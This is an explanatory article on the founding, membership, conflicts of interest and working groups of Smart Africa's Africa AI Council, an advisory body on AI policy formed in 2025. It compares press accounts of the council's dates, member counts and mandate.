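# The Africa AI Council: how Smart Africa's advisory body on artificial intelligence was formed and how it works

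## Smart Africa and how it came to create the council

The Africa AI Council is an advisory body whose task is to recommend how African countries should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). It has 15 members: seven government ministers responsible for information and communication technology (ICT) and eight independent members, several of whom work for companies. Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African states that also includes companies and international organisations, created the council in 2025. Smart Africa is separate from the African Union (AU), the treaty organisation of all 55 African states, but the AU has a seat on Smart Africa's governing bodies.

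The fullest account of the council's founding is Smart Africa's own press release, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), which allAfrica ran as paid content on 18 November 2025. Many later news reports repeat its wording, some almost line for line, so they add little independent confirmation.

### From a broadband manifesto to an alliance of 42 states

Smart Africa began as a plan for cheaper internet. Rwanda hosted the Transform Africa Summit in Kigali from 28 to 31 October 2013, where the heads of state of seven countries (Rwanda, Kenya, Uganda, South Sudan, Mali, Gabon and Burkina Faso) adopted the Smart Africa Manifesto, according to the International Social Security Association. They promised to speed up economic and social development through ICT. The African Union reported that year that ministers had considered the text before the presidents endorsed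 it. The leaders then set up Smart Africa as the agency to carry out the manifesto, according to The New Times' *Connecting the continent accelerating transformation*.

Sources differ on the number of founders. Africa News Agency's *Smart Africa* gives eight rather than seven, without naming them. An early list of partners from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has nine states: the seven plus Senegal and Chad. The count of eight founders may include a country that joined soon afterwards.

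In January 2014, the African Union's heads of state endorsed the manifesto at their assembly in Addis Ababa. According to Brookings' *Why Smart Africa is smart policy*, this extended the manifesto's reach from seven signatories to all 53 African countries, by its count. Endorsing a manifesto is a much lighter commitment than joining an alliance, and membership grew slowly. Some years later, The New Times counted only 22 member countries. Smart Africa still draws on the endorsement for its standing. In a July 2026 statement, reported in allAfrica's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African Ai Summit* (2026), it again presented itself as an alliance endorsed by the African Union.

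The reported number of Smart Africa member countries varies by date and source. It was 40 in February 2025, when *Smart Africa Forms AI Council to Shape Africa’s AI Future* (Benamara, 2025) reported the first announcement of the council, and still 40 that April in *40 African Nations Unite to Form AI Council* (Njoya, 2025). In November 2025, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, cited 42 in his address to that year's Transform Africa Summit. The same week, RADIOTV10's *President Kagame calls for action and collaboration to drive Africa’s digital transformation* (2025) put the membership at "more than 30", which was either out of date or very cautious. Africa News Agency's *Digital* attributes the total of 42 to six new accessions, but that would imply 36 members beforehand, which does not fit the 40 reported in early 2025.

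The alliance's purpose has widened as its membership has grown. It now aims to create a single digital market for Africa by 2030, according to *Global Gateway*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). It recently added AI to an agenda that already included cables, roaming charges and digital identity.

### The Board, the Steering Committee and the Secretariat

The Smart Africa Board is the alliance's highest body, and Kagame chairs it. According to Smart Africa, its members are 42 African heads of state, the AU's Commissioner for Energy and Infrastructure, the Secretary-General of the ITU, and representatives of companies and development partners. The board's session in November 2025 was the twelfth since the alliance began, or roughly one a year, although the African Union's *AU Commission Hosts SMART Africa Board & Steering Committee* (2018) refers to "bi-annual meetings".

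The Steering Committee sits below the Board and handles policies and projects. Its members are ICT ministers, international organisations and companies, and the AU commissioner and the head of the ITU co-chair it. Eight countries took part in the 2018 meeting in Addis Ababa, alongside Microsoft, Intel, Ericsson and others. The committee approved a long list of items, including a roaming hub, the bulk purchase of undersea and satellite internet capacity, and a fund for start-ups. *13th SteerCom of Smart Africa at the Transform Africa Summit, Kigali*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, lists Orange, MTN and Huawei among the companies at a later session. Microsoft and Orange now each have an executive on the Africa AI Council.

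AI was on the Smart Africa Steering Committee's agenda at least a year before the council was. When the committee met in Barcelona in February 2024, the ITU's Secretary-General listed AI among the issues before its members (Bogdan-Martin, 2024, *Smart Africa Steering Committee Meeting*).

The Secretariat, the permanent staff in Kigali, prepares matters for the other two bodies to decide and carries out their decisions. Lacina Koné, an Ivorian engineer, has been its Director General since March 2019. A biography from JICA, the Japanese development agency, credits him with overseeing continental plans for digital identity, start-ups and broadband.

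Smart Africa had also created specialised councils before it turned to AI. In mid-2025, at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy, Koné listed several, including one each for ICT ministers, regulators and national IT agencies. This list comes from the captions in IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025), which the forum warns may contain errors. The AI council follows that pattern but mixes ministers with outsiders. The Board established it, and TechAfrica News (2026) describes it as working "under the leadership of the Smart Africa Steering Committee".

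### Why Kagame and Koné want a common approach

Kagame made his case in Kigali in April 2025, at the first Global AI Summit on Africa. He said that a few countries were developing most of the technology and that geopolitical competition was overshadowing its benefits. He warned against Africa "once again playing catch-up". He asked for investment in electricity, connectivity and skills, which any government could pursue alone, and gave two reasons for acting jointly. Entrepreneurs kept telling him that expanding beyond their home markets was hard, and he blamed much of this on rules that differ between countries. He also said that countries could raise money faster together.

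Koné's argument at the Internet Governance Forum was mostly about scale. "No single nation will be able to build an AI system alone," he said of Africa, and he doubted whether even the continent's 50-odd countries together had the computing power to train models on their own data. He estimated that more than 1,000 African start-ups were downloading foreign models every day and training them on servers outside the continent. Nobody can get information back once it has gone into such a system, he said. He wanted Africans to do the training for the continent's more than 2,000 languages because he expected cultural bias if others did it. He also argued that Africa would have to combine public and private money, given the roughly $500 billion on offer in the United States and $200 billion in France.

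Koné said Africa needed AI models that were useful in farming, health and education. He did not claim that it should race for the strongest ones. The continent's population had grown by roughly a billion since 1980, far faster than its numbers of schools and hospitals, and he hoped that AI could reach rural people in their own languages where teachers and clinics had not.

An audience member asked whether Smart Africa could persuade countries to adopt a single policy instead of each working in isolation. Koné rejected the idea of a single policy, replying that each country is sovereign and that the aim is for national policies of different sizes to fit together. His staff had been comparing the 18 or 19 existing national AI strategies with United Nations and AU guidance. He said that 90% of the strategies already covered ethics, inclusion and sustainability, but he doubted whether they would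 attract private investment.

That answer weakens the case for a council that writes more principles. If the strategies mostly share the same principles, the remaining gaps are in money, computing power and rules that work across borders. Pooling makes sense for all three, since a shared data centre or a larger market is worth more than its separate parts. But an advisory council can only recommend these steps; governments and investors would have to build the data centre, and parliaments would have to change the laws.

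Others on the panel had different priorities. Shikoh Gitau, head of Qhala, a Kenyan company that was helping Smart Africa plan the council, thought that not every country needed an AI strategy yet and that some might do better with a short set of principles. Neema Iyer, founder of the Ugandan civil society organisation Pollicy, asked who is left out when governments meet to discuss AI. She mentioned women's rights organisations, trade unions, journalists and researchers, and she wanted someone to track which foreign interests pay for AI projects in Africa. Her objection concerns who gets to use the common approach once one exists, rather than the argument about scale.

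The economic forecasts in the press coverage differ too widely for either to be a good measure of what cooperation would bring. Njoya cites a GSMA estimate that AI could add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council* gives a figure of up to $30 billion for Sub-Saharan Africa by the same year. The forecasts cover different regions, but that doesn't explain a gap of nearly a hundredfold.

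### From Rabat to Conakry, February to November 2025

Smart Africa announced the council on 4 February 2025 in Rabat, Morocco, at the High-Level Meeting on Artificial Intelligence for Africa. Benamara reported the next day that Smart Africa would hold consultations at the AI Action Summit in Paris later that month and at Mobile World Congress, the telecoms trade fair in Barcelona, in March. It planned to name all 15 members at the Global AI Summit on Africa in April. The Steering Committee endorsed the council about two months after the Rabat announcement.

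The endorsement came at the committee's 20th meeting, in Kigali. According to Efficacy News, the ITU and the AU commissioner co-chaired the meeting, and ministers, development partners and company leaders attended. Smart Africa announced the decision on 3 April. In the communiqué, which Njoya quotes, the committee approved "a dedicated body to lead continental coordination" on computing infrastructure, data, skills, industrial uses and governance. CIO Africa's *Smart Africa Endorses Africa AI Council* adds that the Secretariat was to consult the member states and bring a plan for running the council to the next Transform Africa Summit, then due in Kigali in July.

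The Global AI Summit on Africa, also in Kigali, ran on 3 and 4 April. Kagame used his speech there to thank the AU, Smart Africa and the ITU for championing the council's creation, but the 15 members did not appear. *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025), written for the United Nations Development Programme, does not mention the council. Smart Africa seems to have given no public reason for the delay, but the committee's instruction suggests that the council was not ready to be presented, since the member states had yet to be consulted and there was no operating plan. The Steering Committee made the formal decision on the council, but Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a policy brief from the following month, says the summit endorsed it. The shared city and date explain this discrepancy.

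The July summit was also delayed, and took place in November in Conakry, the capital of Guinea. In the meantime, Smart Africa invited the public to nominate experts by 12 September 2025. The call, which iAfrica published, covered the council's thematic working groups and listed six areas: infrastructure, talent, data, market, investment and governance. Investment had not been a separate area among the five in April.

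The description of the council had also changed. In April the Steering Committee wanted a body to "lead" coordination across the continent. In the call for nominations it was an "advisory body", though one that would steer strategies and mobilise investment. By November Smart Africa was defining the council's mandate as making strategic recommendations. The later wording is more realistic, because none of these announcements gives the council power over a member state.

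The Board held its 12th meeting in Conakry on 12 November, on the sidelines of the summit. *Kigali To Conakry, Kagame Reflects on How AI Can Transform Africa* (Sabiiti, 2025) reports that Kagame chaired the meeting and that AI was on the agenda. "Every delay takes away Africa's credibility," Kagame told the meeting. He was speaking about digital projects in general, but the remark also fits the council's timetable. Africa News Agency reports that the meeting announced the "pre-selection" of ICT ministers and "independent board members". The agency does not connect them to the AI council, but the council consists of these two groups, so they were probably its provisional members.

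The summit drew more than 7,000 participants and 45 ministers, according to *Transform Africa Summit 2025 Confirms the Continental Momentum* by SAMENA Council, a telecoms industry association. Kagame commended Smart Africa in his speech there for "spearheading the creation" of the council. Then, on 18 November, Smart Africa issued a release announcing that the Board had "formally established" the council and naming its 15 members. The AU Commission and the ITU had helped to choose them.

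Smart Africa announced the Board's decision on 18 November 2025 but did not say which day the Board made it. It was probably 12 November, the date of the only Board meeting that the press reported from Conakry, but the evidence only establishes that the decision was made in November.

### Why some accounts give January 2026

Smart Africa founded the council in November 2025, and the council first met in January 2026. Coverage in Zimbabwe, whose ICT minister, Tatenda Mavetera, is one of the seven ministers on the council, contributed a good deal to the mistaken belief that it was founded in January. Zhakata's *Minister joins Africa Artificial Intelligence powerhouse* says the council "was formally constituted on January 5, 2026, in Conakry", but Conakry was the site of the November summit, and the article's quotations from Koné match the November release. On the same newspaper site, The Herald's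 *Smart Africa’s board unveils inaugural AI council* reprints most of that release and correctly dates the founding to "November last year". 263Chat's *Minister Mavetera Joins New Africa AI Council as Continent Pushes Digital Ambitions* (2026) called the council "newly formed" in January, which is fair for a two-month-old body but easy to misread.

Kagame has since confirmed the year. Speaking in Geneva in July 2026, Kagame said that the Board "last year established" the council.

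The council first met by video on Saturday 24 January 2026. Algérie Presse Service's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026) reported this that evening as the inaugural meeting, and Algerian Radio's *Zerrouki Appointed Member of the African Artificial Intelligence Council* (2026) called it an "installation meeting". The members later met in person at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, in a meeting that *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) described as the "inaugural physical gathering".

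Journalists add to the confusion by using "launch" for different events. Capital Business' *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness* (2025) used it for the Rabat announcement, and Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025) used it nine months later for the Board's unveiling. In between, other outlets used it for the endorsement and the call for nominations.

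| Date | Event | Words in the reports |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | Smart Africa announces the council in Rabat | "launched" (Capital Business, ITWeb Africa); "established" (Benamara) |
| 3 April 2025 | Smart Africa makes the Steering Committee's endorsement public | "launch" (CIO Africa); "approved the creation" (Njoya) |
| Up to 12 September 2025 | Smart Africa takes nominations | "launch" (iAfrica) |
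| November 2025 | The Board establishes the council; Smart Africa names the members | "launch" (Biometric Update); "formally established" (allAfrica) |
| 24 January 2026 | The council first meets, by video | "installation meeting" (Algerian Radio) |
| Early March 2026 | The council first meets in person, in Barcelona | "inaugural physical gathering" (Wolfenden) |

Rwandan President Paul Kagame chairs the Smart Africa Board but is not among the council's 15 members. Zhakata's article has the phrase "Chaired by Rwandan President Paul Kagame" directly after a sentence about the council, so a reader could easily conclude that he leads it. Smart Africa did not name a chair when it published the list of members, and none is named in the reports of the January and March meetings. Didier Nkurikiyimfura, Smart Africa's director of emerging technologies and AI, presented the outcomes after the Barcelona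 meeting.

Mavetera chairs a different body, Smart Africa's Council of ICT Ministers, which elected her for a two-year term. Africa News Agency dates the meeting at which she was elected to 24 March 2025. The year may be a misprint for 2026, because the same report lists 42 members in the alliance, which still had 40 in April 2025.

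## How the fifteen members were chosen and whom they represent

Smart Africa chose the council's members together with the ITU and the AU Commission, the African Union's permanent administration. The AU and the ITU gave the choice some outside authority, though both are closely tied to Smart Africa through seats on its Steering Committee and Board.

### The nominations and the size of the field

The call for nominations that closed in September 2025 was open to AI researchers, policy experts, industry leaders, entrepreneurs, academics and civil society workers. Smart Africa required candidates to have a record of leadership in AI, digital innovation, policy or "ecosystem development" (roughly, building up a local technology industry), and to have already helped advance AI in Africa. A professor, a start-up founder or a company's chief lobbyist could meet both requirements. Neither requirement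 concerned a candidate's business interests, although the nomination form may have asked about them.

When it announced the members, Smart Africa also cited geographic balance and coverage of the working groups' six subject areas as aims for the group as a whole. It didn't say how the selectors had weighed those aims against individual merit, or which member covers which area. It had planned to contact shortlisted candidates directly and then publish the final names, so outsiders cannot compare the members with the other shortlisted candidates.

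Published counts of the candidates differ. Smart Africa reported more than 400 applications from people of 57 nationalities in government, academia, civil society and industry, in a release carried by allAfrica. In January 2026, Algeria's telecommunications ministry said its minister had been appointed from among "226 eminent figures, including 54 ministers", according to Algerian Radio. Neither account includes the other's figure or explains the difference. It is unclear whether both figures refer to the contest for the 15 seats, because the call for nominations also covered the working groups.

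The AU has 55 member states, so the 57 nationalities must include at least two from outside Africa. Smart Africa had 42 member countries, so if 54 ministers were candidates, either some countries had more than one or some ministers came from outside the alliance. The call didn't list ministers among those who could apply, and the release describes no separate route for them. If the Algerian figures cover the whole contest, ministers were much more likely to be chosen than other candidates. Seven of the 54 were chosen, about one in eight, compared with eight of the other 172, or fewer than one in 20.

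Tech and Biz's *Microsoft’s Akua Gyekye Elected to Inaugural Africa AI Council* describes an evaluation by the three organisations, although the word "Elected" in its headline could suggest a vote.

### Who the members are

The table gives the members' posts as Smart Africa published them in November 2025.

| Member | Post | Country or employer | Seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sid Ali Zerrouki | Minister of Post and Telecommunications | Algeria | Minister |
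| Boukar Michel | Minister of Telecommunications, Digital Economy and Digitalization | Chad | Minister |
| William Kabogo | Cabinet Secretary for Information, Communications and Digital Economy | Kenya | Minister |
| Bosun Tijani | Minister of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy | Nigeria | Minister |
| Paula Ingabire | Minister of ICT and Innovation | Rwanda | Minister |
| Cina Lawson | Minister of Digital Economy and Transformation | Togo | Minister |
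| Tatenda Mavetera | Minister of ICT, Postal and Courier Services | Zimbabwe | Minister |
| Paulin Basinga | Director for Africa | Gates Foundation | Independent |
| Karim Beguir | Founder and chief executive | InstaDeep | Independent |
| Yasser Shaker | Chief executive | Orange Middle East and Africa | Independent |
| Chenai Chair | Director | Masakhane African Languages Hub | Independent |
| Akua Gyekye | Senior Director and Head of Government Affairs, Africa | Microsoft | Independent |
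| Vukosi Marivate | Chair of Data Science | University of Pretoria | Independent |
| Walid Naffati | Chief executive and editor-in-chief | Tunisie Haut Débit | Independent |
| Alex Okosi | Managing Director for Sub-Saharan Africa | Google | Independent |

The council's eight "independent" members are independent only in the sense that they are not ministers. Five of them run or work for companies. Okosi and Gyekye work for large American technology companies, and Shaker heads the African and Middle Eastern business of Orange, the French telecoms operator. Beguir founded InstaDeep, an AI company that began in Tunis, and Naffati runs a Tunisian technology news outlet. Of the other three, Basinga works for a foundation, Marivate for a university, and Chair for a project that promotes AI in African languages.

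Marivate also has business ties as a co-founder of Lelapa AI, a South African start-up. He helped found the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African machine-learning researchers, and sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, according to IDRC, a Canadian development research agency.

Seven members come from governments, five from companies, and one each from a foundation, a university and a non-profit project. The ministers are one short of a majority, which would matter if the council took a vote.

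Women hold five of the 15 seats. Three are ministers (Ingabire, Lawson and Mavetera) and two are independent members (Chair and Gyekye).

The council's ministers come from all five AU regions, which supports Smart Africa's claim of geographic balance. Kenya and Rwanda are in the east, Nigeria and Togo in the west, Algeria in the north, Chad in the centre and Zimbabwe in the south. The balance is much weaker by population. Nigeria, the most populous state, has a minister on the council, but the next five (Ethiopia, Egypt, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and South Africa) do not, while Togo, with fewer than ten million people, does. Egypt and South Africa are also among the continent's largest economies. No Portuguese-speaking country has a minister on the council. Morocco, where Smart Africa first announced the council, and Guinea, where the Board met in November 2025, also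 have none. Of the seven countries whose leaders adopted the Smart Africa Manifesto in 2013, only Kenya and Rwanda have seats.

The council has seven seats for Smart Africa's 42 member governments, so five out of every six have none. Another thirteen African states are outside the alliance, and their ministers may not have been eligible. Smart Africa's announcement doesn't show which governments put a minister forward, so some may be absent because they weren't interested rather than because they were rejected. Their absence could still weaken the council's advice. A shared data centre or a common market for AI products would be much less useful without Egypt and South Africa, and neither government has a minister helping to write the recommendations.

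The independent members are harder to match to countries, because Smart Africa published their employers but not their nationalities. Marivate teaches in South Africa and Naffati works in Tunisia, so each brings some knowledge of a country that has no minister on the council. Basinga, Shaker, Chair, Gyekye and Okosi have jobs that cover all or much of the continent. None of the eight represents a government, so an independent member from South Africa would not make up for the lack of a South African minister when a recommendation needs a cabinet to act on it.

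### Whether a seat belongs to the person or the post

Several of the ministers have kept their jobs. Tijani was still Nigeria's minister on 3 November 2026, when *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive* (Jeremiah, 2026) reported his remarks on private investment in AI. A few days earlier, Mavetera was asking Zimbabwe's treasury for more money, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). Kihaki's *Govt steps up safety against cybersecurity and data privacy*, an undated article that seems to be from about October 2026, identifies Kabogo as Kenya's Cabinet Secretary.

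Zerrouki was in office when the council first met in January 2026. His title may have changed since then, and the titles of Michel, Ingabire and Lawson may have changed since the announcement. The Herald printed all 15 names and posts again in 2026, but it copied them from Smart Africa's release, so its list is not evidence that anyone still had the same job. The independent members may also have changed employers.

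Smart Africa does not appear to have said publicly whether a member who changes jobs keeps the seat or passes it to their successor in the post. It lists the ministers as "ICT Ministers", so one who left the cabinet would no longer fit the category, but the seat could then go to the successor or to another country. The Algerian ministry presented the appointment as a distinction that Zerrouki had won in a field of 226, which would be an odd way to describe a seat that belonged to Algeria. The question may soon arise in practice, because Kenya holds an election in 2027.

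It is also unclear whether the independent members sit as individuals or represent their employers. The questions in the call for nominations were about a candidate's own record, which suggests a personal seat. But Okosi is presumably useful to the council partly because he can speak for Google in the region, which he could no longer do if he left the company. Similarly, if Gyekye left Microsoft for a regulator, she would still count as independent under Smart Africa's definition, but she would no longer bring Microsoft's view.

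The length of a term is also unclear. Gyekye said she was proud to join the "first cohort", according to Tech and Biz, and Smart Africa called the council "inaugural". Both descriptions imply that other members will follow, but neither source gives a date. There appear to be no published rules on the length of terms, how Smart Africa would replace a member, or when a member must declare an interest and stay out of a discussion. If the Secretariat has such rules internally, publishing them would take little effort and would answer some of the objections to the council's membership.

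### Company and foundation staff as advisers

Okosi, Gyekye and Shaker advise governments on matters in which their employers have a financial interest. The council's infrastructure work covers data centres, cloud computing and connectivity. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing, and Orange sells connectivity. If the council recommended that governments build shared public data centres instead of renting space from foreign providers, Google and Microsoft could lose business. Its governance work covers regulation and standards, which could bind all three companies. Gyekye has the most awkward position, because her job is to handle Microsoft's dealings with African governments and the council brings her together with seven ministers.

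The Gates Foundation's conflict of interest is different because it gives money away. The council's advice on where Africa should direct its AI spending could favour work that the foundation already supports, or steer governments towards its grantees. The foundation also provided start-up funding for the council through the Kenyan company Qhala, according to ITWeb Africa. One of its larger AI projects is in Rwanda, which has a seat on the council. In early 2026, the foundation joined OpenAI in Horizons1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI into health care there.

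Chinasa T. Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the United Nations, uses that programme as an example in her Pan African Review essay *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa’s AI Moment*, which is about African AI policy in general and does not mention the council. She warns of "corporate capture", in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. She reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's national AI strategy, and that lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google led Brazil's government to take content recommendation algorithms out of the high-risk category in its AI bill. She thinks African countries are more exposed to such pressure because their regulators have less capacity.

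Okolo makes the same criticism of foundations, aid agencies and international organisations, which pay for much of the AI research and strategy-writing on the continent. She fears that their priorities will displace local ones. When she raised the subject of capture at a conference in Morocco, an employee of an American chip company replied by listing the firm's projects in Africa. Okolo thought this missed the point, because a company can give away computing power and training while it lobbies against regulation elsewhere.

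In an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, she gave a more practical reason for caution. A company may offer a government low prices for the first couple of years, and the system may become unaffordable once many people depend on it. Contracts can also give a supplier access to sensitive data through clauses that officials lack the expertise to understand. An advisory council could tell ministers what to look for in a contract, though it is less clear that a supplier's own executives would volunteer such warnings.

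Okolo's evidence does not show that a council seat gives a company much extra influence. The companies in her Brazilian example got what they wanted by lobbying, and those in Nigeria helped with a strategy before the council existed. If Smart Africa removed Google and Microsoft from the council, both would still have staff to talk to ministers. A seat does at least make the member's name and employer public. It also gives the member a standing that an ordinary lobbyist lacks, because the council's recommendations are presented as Africa's own.

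Smart Africa defends the membership mainly by pointing to its expertise. Koné said the 15 "bring the expertise, vision, and commitment needed" for Africa to create AI as well as consume it. People who run cloud services or mobile networks know what these cost to build and where projects tend to fail, and few governments employ anyone with that experience. The companies and the foundation also have money, which Koné believes Africa must combine with public funds. Even Okolo, in her newsletter essay *A Lesson for the Global Majority on External AI Influence*, writes that she isn't completely opposed to partnerships with companies or foundations, because government budgets are so limited that such partnerships are often the main reliable source of research funding.

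Smart Africa can also point out that nominations were open to anyone with a suitable record and that the members have a mix of interests. No company has more than one seat. Google and Microsoft are rivals, while Marivate and Chair have worked on African research and languages. The council cannot award contracts or pass laws, so a member with a conflict of interest can do less damage there than inside a regulator.

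These arguments are good reasons to hear from the companies, but weaker reasons to give them seats. The council could call their staff as witnesses or put them on a working group, and still leave the final recommendations to people with less at stake. Open nominations gave outsiders a chance, but the selectors still chose company people for five of the eight independent seats. Rivalry between the companies helps only where they disagree. Google would probably object to advice that favoured Microsoft's cloud, but both could lose if governments had to keep public data on locally owned servers, and neither would have a reason to expose the other's bias on that question.

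Okolo proposes several safeguards that the council could adopt without removing any members. She wants governments to make technology companies disclose their lobbying and their funding of officials and advisory bodies. She also proposes transparent appointments, public funding and conflict-of-interest rules for regulators, though an advisory council perhaps needs less. So far Smart Africa has published who made the selection and how many people applied, a modest part of what she asks for. The obvious next step would be a public register of members' interests, which would also cover ministers, since they may be negotiating with the same companies at home.

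### Civil society and the wider public

In February 2025 Smart Africa presented the planned council as a broad mix. Techpoint Africa's *Smart Africa launches Africa AI Council to drive the continent’s AI ambitions* listed government representatives, business leaders, AI experts, civil society members and academics among its 15 members. Every group is represented on the final list, some only barely. Marivate is the only member whose main post is at a university. Chair is the clearest representative of civil society. Counting Basinga's foundation and Naffati's news outlet would bring the civil society total to three, but most people wouldn't use the term for a large foreign donor or a media business.

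At the Internet Governance Forum in mid-2025, Neema Iyer listed people who are left out when governments discuss AI. Her list provides a rough test of the council's membership. The council has a researcher and a journalist, but no one from a trade union or a women's rights organisation. No member represents workers or consumers, though the council's remit includes skills and market rules that would affect both.

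Some of the criticism came before the members were named. Three weeks after the Rabat announcement, Kristophina Shilongo, a researcher and Mozilla Foundation fellow, published *A People-Centric Approach to AI in Africa Demands More Participation* (2025). She objected that the Global AI Summit on Africa, where Smart Africa then planned to name the members, was invitation-only and sought out executives and officials. She argued that African leaders tend to consult a few trusted sources and "the usual assemblage of AI consultants". Academics and civil society groups often object to the partnerships that governments enter, she wrote, but leaders discount them as obstacles to progress.

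More seats for civil society would meet only part of Shilongo's complaint. She also wants permanent channels through which people can contest an AI project or the way a government has chosen to solve a problem. She thinks the AU's pan-African parliament is already such a channel, but that AU commissioners use it too little because they prefer limited consultation. Even if a trade unionist on the council could argue against a recommendation, a community that objected to a data centre or to the use of its language recordings would still have no way to make the council listen.

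No 15-member body could represent a continent of well over a billion people, and Smart Africa's call for nominations did invite civil society to apply. Consultation would also be slow, and Kagame and Koné created the council partly because they think Africa is already late. But the council could still invite written comments on draft recommendations, or reserve places in its working groups for people the recommendations would affect, without adding members.

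The latest addition to the council's work is the AI Leaders Collective, which Smart Africa and its partner the Digital Impact Alliance announced on 1 December 2026. This network of people from Africa and elsewhere will help the working groups with specific problems. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) lists policymakers, technical experts, researchers, business leaders and "implementation partners" as its participants. The list does not include civil society, and the announcement does not explain how Smart Africa will choose the participants.

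Others have meanwhile set up their own body for these concerns, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, which will advise governments on public participation, local languages and data ownership. Njaaga describes the council in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, and Whitehead (2026) reported its arrival that October in *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*.

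## What the council is asked to do and how it works

The council's mandate is to provide "strategic, actionable recommendations", according to Smart Africa's November 2025 release, which allAfrica carried. The recommendations are meant to lead to AI that everyone in Africa can use, that its makers and buyers deploy responsibly, and that benefits Africans. Smart Africa does not appear to have published a charter or terms of reference that define the mandate more fully. Further detail about the council's work comes from Smart Africa's call for nominations, brief reports of three meetings and a few remarks by Lacina Koné.

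### What an advisory body can and cannot do

The council's mandate is to give strategic and actionable recommendations. A strategic recommendation sets a direction, for example that African countries should train more AI models on the continent. An actionable one specifies what a particular body should do next, for example that five named finance ministries should set aside money for computing time in their next budgets. Actionable advice is more useful to a government and riskier for the council, because anyone can check later whether the ministries followed it.

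An advisory body can gather evidence, compare national laws, draft model rules or contracts for governments to copy, and bring ministers together with investors. It cannot pass a law, raise a tax, buy equipment for a member state or order a government to change its policy. Smart Africa has announced no penalty for a government that ignores the council.

Advice can influence businesses even before any government adopts it. Africapreneurs, a news site for African entrepreneurs, suggests that investors treat the council's newest programme as a sign of future policy. If enough companies do that, a recommendation on data storage could change where they build, even in countries that never adopt it.

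Early press reports described the council's purpose differently. In February 2025 TechAfrica News (2025) listed its mission as collaboration, knowledge exchange and innovation. Two months later, The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI declaration at global summit* (2025) reported that it would shape AI strategies for priorities such as health, education and agriculture. Smart Africa then organised the work by subject instead of by sector. A question about AI in rural clinics therefore does not clearly fall under one subject, and would need people who know about data, connectivity and regulation.

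Some later descriptions have the council doing more than advising governments. Africapreneurs writes that it "leads and coordinates" work on AI strategies at continental level. We Are Tech Africa's *Smart Africa, MeetKai launch sovereign AI infrastructure pilot in five African countries* (2026) reports that Smart Africa also put a pilot project with the American company MeetKai under the council's supervision.

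### From five areas to six

Smart Africa has divided the council's subjects among six working groups of experts. The call for nominations, which iAfrica published in 2025, defines what each group covers. The last column of the table gives each group's nearest equivalent among the five areas the Steering Committee approved in April 2025, as CIO Africa reported them.

| Working group | Subjects in the call for nominations | Area in April 2025 |
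|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Data centres, cloud computing, high-performance computing, connectivity | AI computing infrastructure |
| Data | Data governance, creation of datasets, data ethics, quality standards | Data infrastructure |
| Talent | AI education, skills training, workforce development, capacity building | Skills |
| Market | Commercialisation, start-ups, business models, ecosystem development | Market use cases |
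| Investment | Funding mechanisms, venture capital, development finance, public-private partnerships | None |
| Governance | Regulation, standards, policy frameworks, ethics | Governance policies |

High-performance computing uses large clusters of processors that work together on one task. Developers need it to train big AI models. Development finance is money from public or international lenders whose purpose is economic development.

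Investment is the only new area, and a sensible addition, since a plan for a data centre is of little use without funding. The other areas widened. In April the infrastructure area covered computing for AI, and the working group now also covers connectivity, a longstanding concern of Smart Africa. The market area began with uses for AI and now includes the companies that sell it.

The list was less settled in 2025 than the move from five to six areas suggests. At the Internet Governance Forum in mid-2025, Koné named five areas that did not match the Steering Committee's: computing power, datasets, algorithms, governance and the market, according to the captions in IGF's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025). He left out skills and added algorithms, which he linked to his worry about cultural bias. An undated article, *African Cybersecurity Forum mulls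 over creating AI Council Africa*, gives a different five: digital transformation, infrastructure, skills, data and the market. Every version includes data, the market, and either computing or infrastructure.

Koné had treated algorithms as a separate area, but the council's groups do not, so no group has AI models as its main subject. If someone proposed to train a model in Hausa, Swahili and Shona, the data group could advise on recordings and texts, the infrastructure group on processors, the market group on customers and the governance group on testing for bias, but none of them would clearly be in charge. Ethics appears under both data and governance, and the financing of data centres could belong to either infrastructure or investment. AI safety is not among the listed subjects, although Brookings had proposed a temporary working group on it.

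Smart Africa does not seem to have announced the names of the experts in the working groups. It is also unclear how large the groups are and whether a council member leads each one. Who leads them affects the balance of interests on the council, because a cloud company executive who heads the infrastructure group would have more say over its proposals than one who only comments on the finished text.

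### Three meetings in 2026

The council met three times between January and July 2026. Algeria's telecommunications ministry is the main source for two of the meetings, because its minister, Sid Ali Zerrouki, is a member and the ministry issued a statement after each.

At the video meeting on 24 January, the members discussed a roadmap for putting the council into operation and ways to carry out "the African strategy on artificial intelligence", according to the ministry's statement, reported by Algerian Radio. They also went over a calendar of meetings for the year and considered creating specialised technical working groups. The ministry reported no decisions on these matters, which is normal for a first meeting.

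Oddly, the members were still only considering working groups. Smart Africa had invited nominations for six groups the previous summer, and said in the call that the Steering Committee had already endorsed the groups. The ministry may have meant smaller technical teams within the six groups. More likely, Smart Africa had collected the nominations but not yet set up the groups, since the ministry reported the start of six committees in July.

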